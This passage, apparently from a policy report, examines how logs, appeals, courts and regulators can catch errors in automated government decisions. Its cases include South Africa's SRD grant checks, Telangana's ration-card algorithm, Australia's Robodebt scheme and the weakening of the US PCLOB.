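A log of face searches also records whom the police were interested in, and it may show where those people were. A more complete log therefore makes it easier for an official to find critics of the government. The examiners found that the city had built its own bank of face images from the RENAPER photographs.

Two of the plaintiffs in Buenos Aires asked the appeals court how many more people would have disappeared if Argentina's last dictatorship had had such a system. The court called the argument hypothetical and unfounded, and replied that democratic bodies had adopted the system, that an undemocratic government could abuse almost any policy, and that the law provided controls to prevent misuse. This is a fair answer to the claim that the technology is always unlawful. But the court also found that the city had started using the system before all of those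 controls were in place, and stored records can outlast the government that collected them.

The concern also applies today. Amnesty International reports that Argentina's national government has created databases of protesters and bought a licence for the facial recognition service Clearview AI. Some of the 21 people Amnesty interviewed in Buenos Aires had cut back on protesting because they feared being identified or facing repression later. An outside copy of a log gives them little protection if the body holding it answers to the same government or one of its allies.

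In such a place, the log should record officials' actions in detail and as little as possible about everyone else. It can show which officer searched for a person and under which case number, without storing that person's movements. Giving affected people access to their own records also needs care, because a police officer or a violent partner could force someone to open theirs. Better logging will not make a system safe if the system cannot work without a permanent record of where everybody goes.

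### Asking for the last three cases

An assessor can learn a lot by asking the deployer about the last three times a log entry changed a decision. For each, the assessor should see the original entry and find out who noticed it, what that person did, and how long the correction took. The change should have affected a person's case, a staff member's access or how the agency uses the system. Repairs to crashed software don't count.

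If all three cases began with a lawsuit or a newspaper story, the agency's staff are probably not reading the log. If the agency has no cases, it may have had no problems, but the assessor can test this. With the agency's written permission, an employee searches for a fictional person without entering a case number, and the assessor counts the days until somebody asks why. If nobody has asked after a month, the agency should assume it would miss real misuse too.

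## Measuring whether appeals correct errors

The widow knows that she sold the motorcycle, but the agency's logs would not show it. An appeal lets her say so, but this helps only if somebody listens and can restore the grant. Agencies often publish the share of appeals that succeed, but this figure is hard to interpret. For example, people file about a million appeals a month over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, and almost all fail.

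### Two automatic checks

The South African government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 (roughly $20) a month to about 8 million people and will run until March 2028, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can apply for the grant only online and only in English. For the country's other grants, staff of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) can help applicants in person.

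An applicant's income must be below R624 a month. SASSA repeats two automatic checks of this every month. It looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance, student aid and tax, and it asks the banks how much money reached the applicant's account. These checks are much simpler than Kenya's regression, but they also produce errors. A database may still list someone who stopped receiving unemployment benefits long ago. The bank check counts gifts, loans and money held for someone else. The state's lawyer also revealed in court that the checks use data from two months earlier, so a person who lost a job in September could fail October's check because of August's wages.

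### An appeal without new evidence

Applicants have 90 days to appeal, again online, to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. The regulations bar applicants from submitting evidence that was not in the original application, and the application form has no space to explain a deposit. Howson and colleagues conclude that in practice the appeal repeats the bank check, which is very unlikely to give a different result. SASSA's own data show that every appeal from June to October 2022 against a refusal for having too much money failed. There were roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million of these appeals a month.

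The state's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, described the process more favourably to the Supreme Court of Appeal. He said that applicants learn why SASSA refused them, can correct the database concerned, and can then rely on the tribunal to check it again (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This could work for somebody whose student record is out of date, if the student aid office updates it in time. It does not help a woman who received money on behalf of her mother, because the bank's record is correct and the mistake was to treat the money as her income. She needs a person who can consider her explanation. Kenya's automated appeal line may have the same weakness.

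### A survey of people who missed out

Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 people who had gone without the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. All were of eligible age and too poor to afford food and other basic needs. The researchers compared respondents' reported income and financial support with the official rules and found that about 76% of the sample qualified for the grant in an average month. Of the 542 respondents who had appealed at least once since April 2022, only 5.9% had ever won an appeal.

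This does not show that 76% of refusals are wrong, because the sample includes people who never applied and people whom SASSA approved but did not pay. The sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited most respondents through Facebook and campaign groups and interviewed only 112 in person. Nobody checked respondents' reported incomes. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is suing the government over the grant.

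The respondents' explanations of their bank deposits are probably more informative than the 76%. SASSA had refused these respondents because of another source of income, although they seemed eligible. The researchers asked them what money had reached their accounts. Of the 230 transfers they described, 51 were received on behalf of somebody else and only 31 were for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members, who sometimes paid into the respondent's account. Another had borrowed from a moneylender to buy food for Christmas. A reviewer could have resolved many of these cases by asking one question and looking at a bank statement.

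The checks also passed some ineligible people. In December 2023, SASSA approved 72 of the 234 respondents whom the researchers assessed as ineligible. Some of the 72 may have earned cash, which the bank check cannot detect.

### The High Court's findings and the state's replies

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the Institute and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. The judge, Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, declared several parts of the system unconstitutional:

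- the online-only rule, to which he added a right to apply at SASSA's offices;
- the database checks, because both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable;
- the bank checks, because they ignore why money arrived;
- the ban on new evidence in appeals;
- SASSA's failure to pay 10% to 15% of the people it approved each month.

He also limited "income" to money that people regularly receive from work, business or investments, and ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

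The state had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The National Treasury argued that a wider appeal, with new evidence, would correct mistakes in the bank check. Twala was not persuaded that this would be enough, because an applicant would still go without money between the application and the appeal.

The Treasury defended the checks mainly by arguing that a grant this large needs safeguards against fraud, and that no other method proves an individual's income as reliably as bank records. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found that these were unreasonable and served to hold down the number of recipients, which the Treasury denied. The risk of fraud is a good reason to look at bank deposits, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear what a deposit was for, since a reviewer can ask for proof.

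Cost was the other large objection. The Treasury's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, as Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*. That range depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it is a poor guide to the cost of hearing appeals properly. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, complained that the Treasury had presented the maximum costs without context.

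The High Court's order has not yet changed the system. *Advocacy groups confident in their SRD grant case against the State* (Khumalo, 2025) reports that the government obtained permission to appeal in March 2025, which campaigners said effectively suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. On 25 November, the parties were still waiting for its decision.

### What a low success rate can prove

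In September 2024 the Department of Social Development announced that about 98% of the 10 million SRD appeals in the previous financial year had failed. The Citizen reports that roughly 112,000 succeeded, which is closer to 1% than 2%. The department presented the result as a sign of better checking. Its director of appeals said most appellants now realised that appealing "may not yield positive results". At the 2026 hearing, Brickhill gave similar figures, a million appeals a month with 99% refused, but called them a "massive red flag".

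The success rate alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it would be low either if SASSA's first decisions were accurate or if the tribunal could not see the errors. As with an override rate, it only limits the share of errors that the tribunal can have corrected, and the limit depends on how many appellants SASSA wrongly refused:

largest possible share of errors corrected = success rate ÷ share of appellants wrongly refused

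The table applies this to a million appeals, of which 10,000 succeed. The shares in the first column are assumptions.

| Appellants wrongly refused | Errors among a million appeals | Most that 10,000 successes could correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 20% |
| 33% | 330,000 | 3% |
| 75% | 750,000 | 1.3% |

These are upper limits, because some of the successful appellants may not have been eligible.

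Brickhill told the court that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. According to Howson and colleagues, this estimate comes from a 2021 study of the original database checks, before SASSA applied the bank check to everyone. Twala's judgment cites another 2021 estimate, that SASSA refused 35% of eligible people. Neither figure describes today's appellants. People who are sure they qualify may be more likely to appeal, which would raise the share of wrong refusals among appellants. But appealing online is easy for anyone with a phone, so many ineligible people may appeal too.

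Other evidence makes it hard to believe that nearly all the first decisions are accurate. SASSA acknowledged early on that the bank check cannot distinguish regular income from other payments. A tribunal that could correct the resulting errors would surely have found at least a few among the millions of appeals that failed in 2022. A high success rate would not prove that the tribunal was good, though, because careless first decisions or a tribunal that approves almost everyone could also produce one.

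The success rate also depends on whether an agency counts appeals or people. SASSA reassesses applicants monthly, so one person can appeal many times a year. If many did, the 10 million appeals came from far fewer than 10 million people. Repeat appeals may also explain why 5.9% of the appellants in the survey had won at least once, although only about 1% of appeals succeed. If each appeal had an independent 1% chance, a person who appealed six times would have a 5.9% chance of winning at least once.

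The share of decisions changed also depends on which stages of review are counted. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) reports that a review committee fully confirmed 83% of the welfare decisions it considered in the year to June 2025. But staff had overturned 2,281 decisions before they reached the committee. Counting both stages, about 37% of the roughly 7,000 requests for review led to a full or partial change. Counting only the committee's decisions would greatly understate how many errors the system corrected.

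### Finding people to hear a million appeals

Van Eeden said that about 15 million people are on the SRD system and that replacing its automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He has a point. Spending ten minutes on each of 15 million cases every month would take 2.5 million hours a month. If each reviewer did 120 hours of casework a month, SASSA would need more than 20,000 reviewers.

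But software can make the first decision while people hear the appeals. Reviewing a million appeals at ten minutes each takes about 167,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 1,390 reviewers at 120 hours each. If each reviewer cost R30,000 a month (an invented figure), they would cost about R500 million a year, or 1.5% of the grant's R33.6 billion budget for 2024/25. If a third of the appellants were eligible and won, their grants would cost another R122 million a month, but the state already owes them this money under its own rules.

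Hiring 1,390 people would still be difficult. The same tribunal hears appeals about South Africa's other grants, and these appeals numbered only 2,591 as of 30 September 2022, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. Ten minutes is probably enough to read an explanation and compare it with a bank statement, but a reviewer who has to phone the applicant might need half an hour, which would triple the number of staff needed.

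SASSA could reduce the work by preventing repeat appeals. If a reviewer accepts that a woman receives her mother's earnings every month, that decision could stand for six months so she doesn't have to appeal again. SASSA could also ask applicants about a deposit before refusing them, and have the student aid office correct outdated entries in bulk. If these changes halved the number of appeals, they would also halve the number of reviewers needed.

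### What to record about each appeal

An agency should be able to say what happens to people at every stage, including those who give up. Some of the most useful measures are cheap to collect:

- **Notice.** The agency should find out what share of the people it refuses know about the refusal and the right to appeal. SASSA contacts applicants through the phone number on their application, which may belong to someone else. During a 2026 review of other grants, it suspended some payments without warning, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).
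- **Reasons.** A sample of applicants should read their refusal messages and try to identify the record or deposit that caused the problem. "Alternative income source identified", one of SASSA's stated grounds, would leave most people guessing.
- **Time.** The agency should report the average wait and how long the slowest tenth of appeals take. SRD appellants may wait 90 days for an answer about a monthly grant.
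- **Cost.** This includes mobile data, fares, documents and lost wages. Some applicants have struggled to pass SASSA's facial recognition check with an older identity book, and a new card costs R140, or 38% of a month's grant.
- **Help.** The agency should record who helped each appellant and in what language. The state says that kiosks at SASSA's offices now help applicants, but Brickhill replied that only some offices have them.

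A deadline is more useful if missing it has a consequence. The Scottish Government's *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018* progress report explains that if Scotland's benefits agency takes too long to reconsider a decision, the claimant can go straight to an independent tribunal.

An agency could test whether help changes the outcome of appeals by offering an adviser to a randomly chosen half of appellants. Comparing people who found an adviser with those who did not would be misleading, because advisers may choose the strongest cases. If the half offered help win far more often, many of the others are probably losing for reasons unrelated to their eligibility.

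Success rates should be broken down by the ground for refusal as well as by region, language, sex, disability and type of identity document. In the survey, people SASSA had refused over a failed identity check seemed more likely to win their appeals than those it had refused over income, though only 32 appeals succeeded in all. This breakdown can show which kind of error the tribunal cannot correct.

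The agency should count an appeal as a correction only after the appellant receives the money. SASSA fails to pay 10% to 15% of approved applicants. If the same share of successful appellants go unpaid, 10,000 successful appeals would lead to 8,500 to 9,000 payments.

### Rechecking a random sample of refusals

None of these records can show how many refusals were wrong. To find out, someone independent of SASSA, such as a university or the national audit office, has to recheck a random sample of refusals. Courts can also order rechecks, as has happened in India.

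The sample should come from all the refusals in one month, whether or not the person appealed. An interviewer who speaks the applicant's language would ask about income, look at bank statements with the applicant's consent, and apply the official rules before seeing SASSA's answer. If about a third of refusals were wrong, rechecking 1,000 of them could estimate the error rate to within three percentage points. If each case took an hour and a half, including travel, 13 interviewers could finish in a month.

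The interviewers will not be able to find everyone, and the people they miss may differ from the rest. Suppose they reach 800 of the 1,000 people and find that SASSA wrongly refused 240 of them, or 30%. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if SASSA was right about everyone they could not reach, to 44%, if it was wrong about all of them. The report should give this range. The interviewers should also visit people whose phone numbers no longer work instead of replacing them with others who are easier to reach.

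Combining this result with the appeal records gives an estimate of the share of errors that appeals correct. In mid-2024 SASSA was assessing about 17.1 million applicants a month and approving about 8.6 million, leaving about 8.5 million without approval. If a recheck found that 30% of those 8.5 million decisions were wrong, there would be about 2.6 million errors a month, and 10,000 successful appeals could correct at most 0.4% of them. This is much lower than the 3% in the earlier example because it also counts errors affecting people who did not appeal.

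The same interviewers should recheck some approvals. This would give the Treasury a better estimate of how much money goes to ineligible people, and show whether a less strict bank check would increase that amount. Applicants will be reluctant to take part if they think they could lose the grant by answering honestly, so the interviewers should promise not to pass individual answers to SASSA without the applicant's permission. If they find that someone was wrongly refused, they should offer to send the evidence to SASSA, which should pay the missing months without requiring an appeal.

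Even this recheck would leave out people who never applied. In the survey, 575 respondents had received no grant in the three months, and a quarter of them had not applied under the current rules. About 70% of these non-applicants appeared to be eligible. Some did not know how to apply or had no device to apply with, and others thought SASSA would refuse them. To count such people, the government would have to add questions about the grant to a national household survey.

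## Judging whether a court ruling reaches those affected

A court can order an unwilling agency to recheck its refusals. India's Supreme Court did this in April 2022, after the state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, which entitle poor families to subsidised food. By July 2022 officials had approved 15,471 applications from families who had lost their cards. It is hard to say whether that is a success, because nobody has measured how many of the other families were also entitled to a card.

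### How a rickshaw puller acquired a car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her ration card let her and her husband buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that the state cancelled her card in 2016 and took four years to answer her application for a new one. In 2021 it refused because her husband, a rickshaw puller who was dying of cancer, supposedly owned a car.

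The car belonged to Syed Hyder Ali, while Bee's husband was Syed Ali. Samagra Vedika, a system built by Posidex Technologies, had matched the two men as one person. The system searches up to 30 government databases and marks a family as ineligible if it finds, for example, a four-wheeled vehicle or a regular job.

These databases often spell the same name differently, so the system cannot just look for identical entries. It uses a technique called entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) explains. The software first groups records that could plausibly belong to one person, to avoid comparing every possible pair. It then scores how similar the records in each pair are, using details such as name, address and date of birth, and combines the likely matches into one profile. Accepting loose matches allows it to link "Murali" with "Muralee", but also causes it to link some strangers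 with similar names. If it accepts only close matches, it will miss some real car owners.

The vehicle register was wrong in the invented widow's case, but here it was right about the car, so an official who looked it up would have found a real vehicle. The mistake was linking that car to Bee's husband.

Officials had to consult the system before deciding on an application. They could depart from its result only by giving reasons and evidence. Asking for reasons is sensible, but officials who accepted the result didn't have to give any. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, the newsroom behind the investigation, that they simply reject anyone the algorithm identifies as rich, because people lie about their wealth.

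Proving that someone does not own a car is also hard. Bee traced the registration number to its real owner with help from ASEEM, a local charity. Officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, then refused her again, saying her family earned too much. The reporters found that this was untrue. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024.

### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's information technology department, told the reporters that the older system of in-person checks was opaque, depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption". His complaint has some basis, since Indian officials have diverted subsidies in the past, and a clerk who alone decides whether a family is poor can ask for a bribe.

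But stricter eligibility checks deal with only some of the corruption. Maher Bee, another woman refused because of a car her family did not own, said she buys the same subsidised rice at a higher price from dealers who siphon it off. The state could also have kept the database checks while telling families why it was cancelling their cards.

Ranjan told South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. That figure doesn't measure how many genuine applications the algorithm rejected, since a system that refused everybody would filter out 100% of spurious ones. The government has also said that the algorithm links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, but it has not published data that would let anyone check this, and Amnesty could not get access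 to the software to test it.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

The activist SQ Masood, who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in Telangana's High Court. The court dismissed the case in March 2021 on the ground that the pandemic lockdown had ended. Masood then went to the Supreme Court.

The state's lawyer told the judges that a "system check" had identified the bogus cards. According to *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt's cancelling 19 lakh ration cards* (19 lakh is 1.9 million), Justice B.R. Gavai replied that this meant a computer was deciding without human intervention, and asked why the families had received no notice.

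In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field checks of every card it had cancelled under directives the central government issued in 2016, and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. The checks had to happen "expeditiously", but the order set no deadline for them. The state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, had to report on progress in an affidavit, and the case was to return to court after three weeks. The order did not mention Samagra Vedika or compensation for missed food.

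Officials in Hyderabad district planned to recheck about 163,000 cards and hoped to finish in 15 days, which is nearly 11,000 cards a day. If each visit took half an hour, including travel, they would have needed about 680 people working eight-hour days. A much smaller team would probably have had to rely on the records again.

The statewide figures count only families who applied for a recheck:

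| Stage | Number | Share of cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | About 1,900,000 | 100% |
| Applications received | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed by July 2022 | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

The court had ordered checks of all the cards, but these figures do not show that anybody visited the other 1.4 million families. If nobody did, the state had replaced the checks with another appeal that families had to start themselves.

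### Why 7.5% is not the algorithm's error rate

Officials approved 15,471 of the 205,734 applications they processed, or 7.5%. The true share of cards that the state wrongly rejected could be higher or lower than this, so the reporters' conclusion that it was at least 7.5% doesn't follow.

One reason is that the applicants were self-selected. As with the South African appeals, people who were sure they qualified may have been more likely to apply, but some of the poorest families may never have heard about the checks, or may have moved away to find work.

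Samagra Vedika also did not cause every cancellation. The state had 17 grounds for cancelling a card, according to Deccan Herald, and Masood's lawyer complained that numbers from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, had been entered wrongly. Kerala Kaumudi (2021) reported that the Supreme Court had demanded an explanation after 30 to 40 million cards nationwide were cancelled for not being linked to Aadhaar. The reporters' count of Telangana's cancellations starts in 2014, two years before the state first tried Samagra Vedika in its food scheme.

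The rechecks may have been wrong too. If officials replaced one bad reason for refusing an applicant with another, as they did with Bee, the figures would count that refusal as correct. A family's circumstances may also have changed since 2016, so a correct answer in 2022 does not show whether the original decision was right.

Even among the applicants, the final approval rate was uncertain in July 2022, because 286,165 applications were still undecided. The rate could end up anywhere from 3.1%, if officials rejected all of them, to 61%, if they approved them all.

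The 7.5% figure also doesn't necessarily contradict the government's claim of less than 5%, because the two may be shares of different totals. Suppose a system checks 10 million families and marks 1 million as ineligible, 100,000 of them wrongly. Those mistakes would affect 1% of the families checked but 10% of those marked ineligible.

A recheck in the state of Haryana, which uses a similar family database, gave a very different result. According to The Reporters' Collective, Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the database were eligible. The database had listed one 102-year-old man as dead, and he staged a wedding procession to prove he was alive.

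To estimate how many cancellations were wrong, a court should order independent visits to a random sample, like the recheck of South African refusals proposed earlier. A thousand visits would have given the Supreme Court a better estimate than half a million applications did, and much sooner. If many of the sampled cancellations had been wrong, the court could have ordered the state to restore all the cards until officials had checked them.

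### What happened after July 2022

Masood told South First in January 2024 that the Supreme Court was still hearing the case. Masood also said the chief secretary had told the court that about a million people had reapplied and that the state was considering their applications. Parasa (2024), a fact-checker, cites a December 2023 press report that officials had restored about 983 cards. That figure may cover only Medchal district, which had lost 95,040 cards. A statewide total of 983 would be hard to reconcile with the earlier 15,471 approvals.

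Some women also went to the High Court themselves. In November 2023, the court ruled that Maher Bee was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued new ones, but she still had to pay more for rice after the ruling.

Meanwhile, the state kept using Samagra Vedika. South First reported in January 2024 that the newly elected government was using it to screen applications for new cards. This did not breach the Supreme Court's order, which covered only past cancellations.

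The new government later added more human checks. *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1* reports that the government based eligibility on a November 2024 household survey, identified 668,000 families and invited objections at local meetings. *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials also visited applicants' homes, though they still looked for vehicles and checked electricity bills. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika still has a role.

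The state has issued about 1.5 million cards since the change of government, according to Hyderabad Mail's *Hyderabad tops beneficiaries under Telangana food security scheme*. Many of the families who lost their cards may be among the recipients, but the total also includes families who never had one, so it doesn't measure how many wrongful exclusions the state has corrected. Some cardholders may also lose their rations again. Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* describes a new identity check that people had to complete to keep receiving food without interruption.

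A new card does not make up for the years without one. At the prices the reporters gave, 12 kilograms of rice a month was worth about 468 rupees to Bee and her husband, or roughly 39,000 rupees (about $480) over seven years.

### Five questions to ask about a court

Someone deciding whether to rely on a court can ask the same questions that the Telangana case raises:

- Who can sue? India allows petitions in the public interest, so Masood could act for families who could not afford a lawyer or did not know why they had lost their cards.
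- How long does a case take? About six years passed between the 2016 directives and the Supreme Court's order.
- Does the order cover people who did not sue? This one covered cancelled cards throughout Telangana, but it did not apply to similar systems in Haryana, Tamil Nadu or Karnataka.
- Who checks that the government complies? The court relied on an affidavit from the government it had just criticised, and appointed no independent inspector.
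- Does the system keep running meanwhile? Samagra Vedika did.

A court can do well on one of these and badly on another. In Australia, people could challenge automated decisions fairly easily, but winning did not stop the scheme that produced them.

### Robodebt: winning one case at a time

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and demanded money back. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July, when Australia's tax year begins, and December, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits from January to June. Averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work. Unless she can find old payslips, she might receive a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

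People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and others reached similar conclusions. The welfare department could have appealed these rulings, which would have led to a public decision on whether its method was lawful. It did not appeal and kept using the method. The tribunal did not normally publish its first-level welfare decisions, so most people with the same kind of debt never learned that others had won.

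The department could also avoid a ruling by dropping a debt. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department withdrew its claim against her, which left the court with little to decide. The court finally declared a debt invalid in Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, days after the government had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

The Federal Court later approved the settlement of a class action, a single case covering many people with the same complaint. The court said in its 2021 judgment that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, described how officials had continued the scheme despite warnings that it was unlawful.

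The tribunal probably helped the people who appealed, but it failed as a check on the system because the department could treat each defeat as a dispute about one person. An assessor should look at what an agency does after it loses. If it repays the winner but leaves the software unchanged, the next person with the same problem has to bring their own case. The assessor should also ask how many cases the agency settled or withdrew just before a judgment, since these won't appear in a list of rulings.

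### Glukhin v. Russia: a ruling without a state to obey it

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the protest online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of a demonstration, and his appeal failed.

Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. He said the police had used facial recognition to identify and find him. This was hard to prove because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology or to show him any record of it. The court inferred that they had used it, partly because they had found him so quickly and offered no other explanation. In July 2023, it ruled that Russia had violated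 his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him compensation.

By then Russia had left the system. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being bound by the Convention that September. The court could still rule on earlier events. But in June 2022 Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments, and the committee of governments that supervises compliance has little power over a former member.

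Glukhin could sue, and an independent court understood his complaint and ruled in his favour, but this did not make the Moscow police likely to stop using their cameras in this way. Someone assessing a safeguard in Russia should therefore give the judgment almost no weight. It may be more useful to people in the 46 states that remain members, because they can rely on its reasoning in their own courts.

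### Slow, narrow, ignored or captured

An affected person may be unable to tell these problems apart, because in each case the money or food does not arrive. An assessor can usually tell which problem occurred by checking court records and what happened afterwards.

| Problem | Evidence for it | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The court is slow | Long gaps between filing, hearings and judgment | Whether one side keeps asking for delays |
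| The government obeys a narrow ruling | The claimant gets a remedy, but others in the same position do not | Whether the other people's circumstances really are the same |
| The government ignores the ruling | The deadline has passed, and people covered by the order have received nothing | Whether an appeal has lawfully suspended the order |
| The court is captured | Judges lose posts or cases after ruling against the government, or similar disputes end differently when the government is a party | Whether ordinary rules or stronger evidence explain the pattern |

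The South African grant ruling, for example, has not taken effect because the government appealed. The appeal has delayed the order, but it would be unfair to say the government ignored it. India offers a better example of an order not being followed. According to headlines on Bar and Bench's *ration cards* page, the Supreme Court gave states two months in March 2024 to issue cards to 80 million migrant workers. In July it called their failure to do so "atrocious", and in October it was still warning the government about delays.

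A government can also comply with a court order and leave the underlying risk in place. In 2015 a Supreme Court order ended a project that linked Indian voters' records with Aadhaar. The Reporters' Collective (2025) found that the Election Commission did not require Telangana to delete the voter data it had received, and the state later used the data for other purposes. A court that stops a system should also decide what happens to its data.

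Capture is the hardest of the four to establish, because governments win many cases for good reasons. The Australian government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended later in 2017. The timing is a reason to ask how the government chose tribunal members, but it doesn't prove that the government was punishing him. In the Buenos Aires face recognition case, a higher court removed the first judge at the city's request, yet his replacement also ruled against the city. To find a pattern, an assessor needs a series of cases, including those the government lost.

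The Telangana order took a long time to arrive and was broad in its terms, but the state seems to have carried it out only in part. To find out what such a ruling achieved, an assessor can pick 50 people at random from the list of those it should have helped and ask each what they received and when. If none has received anything, the ruling has probably reached fewer than about 7% of the people on the list.

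## Checking whether regulators and auditors can act independently

The families in Telangana had to wait for somebody to sue. A regulator can inspect an agency's files without a lawsuit, and an auditor can test a system before it refuses anyone, but they will do so only if they are able and willing to act.

A weak regulator lacks the staff, money or legal power to find errors and punish breaches. A captured regulator serves the organisations it should oversee. The two can look alike from outside because both may publish annual reports and never fine anyone. But if a donor pays for ten more engineers, the weak regulator can inspect more systems, while the captured one may just write longer reports clearing them.

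A government that doesn't want anyone to inspect its welfare system can underfund the regulator. Extra money then helps only if the government cannot take it away. An assessor who finds an empty post should therefore ask who could fill it and who benefits from leaving it empty.

### What a regulator needs in order to act

An assessor can check most of a regulator's capacity from public documents and a few interviews:

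- Does the law cover the state's own systems? India's data protection act of 2023, for example, lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order.
- How many members are in post, and how many must be present for a formal decision?
- How much of this year's budget has arrived, and who can cut it?
- How many staff can test software themselves, instead of reading the vendor's description of it?
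- Can inspectors copy data and run their own cases through a system without its owner's consent, and when did they last do so?
- Whom has the regulator punished, for what, and did they comply?

Staff numbers are more informative when the assessor converts them into inspections per year. In an invented example, a country has 60 public AI systems, and a proper inspection of one takes 50 working days. Two engineers with 180 days each could inspect about seven systems a year. Each system would then be inspected roughly once every eight years, and many would change several times between inspections.

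Past sanctions are especially informative, because a regulator needs members, evidence and legal power to impose one. A fine against a ministry is better evidence of independence than a dozen fines against small companies. In July 2023, for example, South Africa's Information Regulator fined the country's justice department R5 million for failing to comply with an order to fix its data security.

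Nigeria's data protection law gives people a right much like Article 22 of the GDPR. In its 2024 annual report, quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), the country's Data Protection Commission says that many organisations seem to disregard the requirement for a real human, a practice it calls "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission also strongly suspected that many people had lost benefits without learning the real reason.

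The Commission can punish large companies, and fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025. But to find evidence for its suspicion, it would need a check such as demanding 100 refused applications from each of ten lenders and asking who reviewed them. An assessor should find out whether it has done a check like this, and whether any of its sanctions concerned missing human review.

Responsibility for the Nigerian government's own AI is less clear. Public bodies already need approval for IT projects from another agency, NITDA, which could withhold it from a system that has no named reviewer. allAfrica argues that neither this approval process nor contracts can replace public employees who know how to test a system.

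A country may also have an AI institute that never examines its welfare software. Kenya and Singapore belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these institutes exist to study the most advanced models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

### How an American watchdog lost its quorum

Rich countries have this problem too. EU member states were slow to set up AI Act authorities, which contributed to the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. In the United States, it took only days for an existing regulator to lose the ability to make formal decisions.

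The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examines whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. According to the privacy group EPIC (2025), the White House dismissed the chair and two other members in January 2025, which left one part-time member, Beth Williams. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* reports that the board then could not issue a report on facial recognition in aviation, which it had studied for several years.

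Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled their dismissals illegal in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*). But the dispute apparently remained unresolved in November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board.

The members' case has probably become harder to win. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) says that the ruling lets presidents dismiss independent commissioners at will, although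 a separate decision preserved protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. A 2024 assessment that recorded these commissioners as protected would now be out of date, so this check is worth repeating after major rulings and elections.

The board's staff are still working and still willing to criticise an agency. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists staff reports from 2026, including one which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". Another concluded that Section 702, a major surveillance programme, was among the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. Williams, the only member who appears on the page, publicly urged Congress to renew the programme, with no other member there to publish a dissent.

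Only the president can nominate new members, so more money would not restore the quorum. European governments also have an interest in the quorum, because the board helps check the safeguards behind an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Williams met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss that role.

### How a regulator comes to serve the regulated

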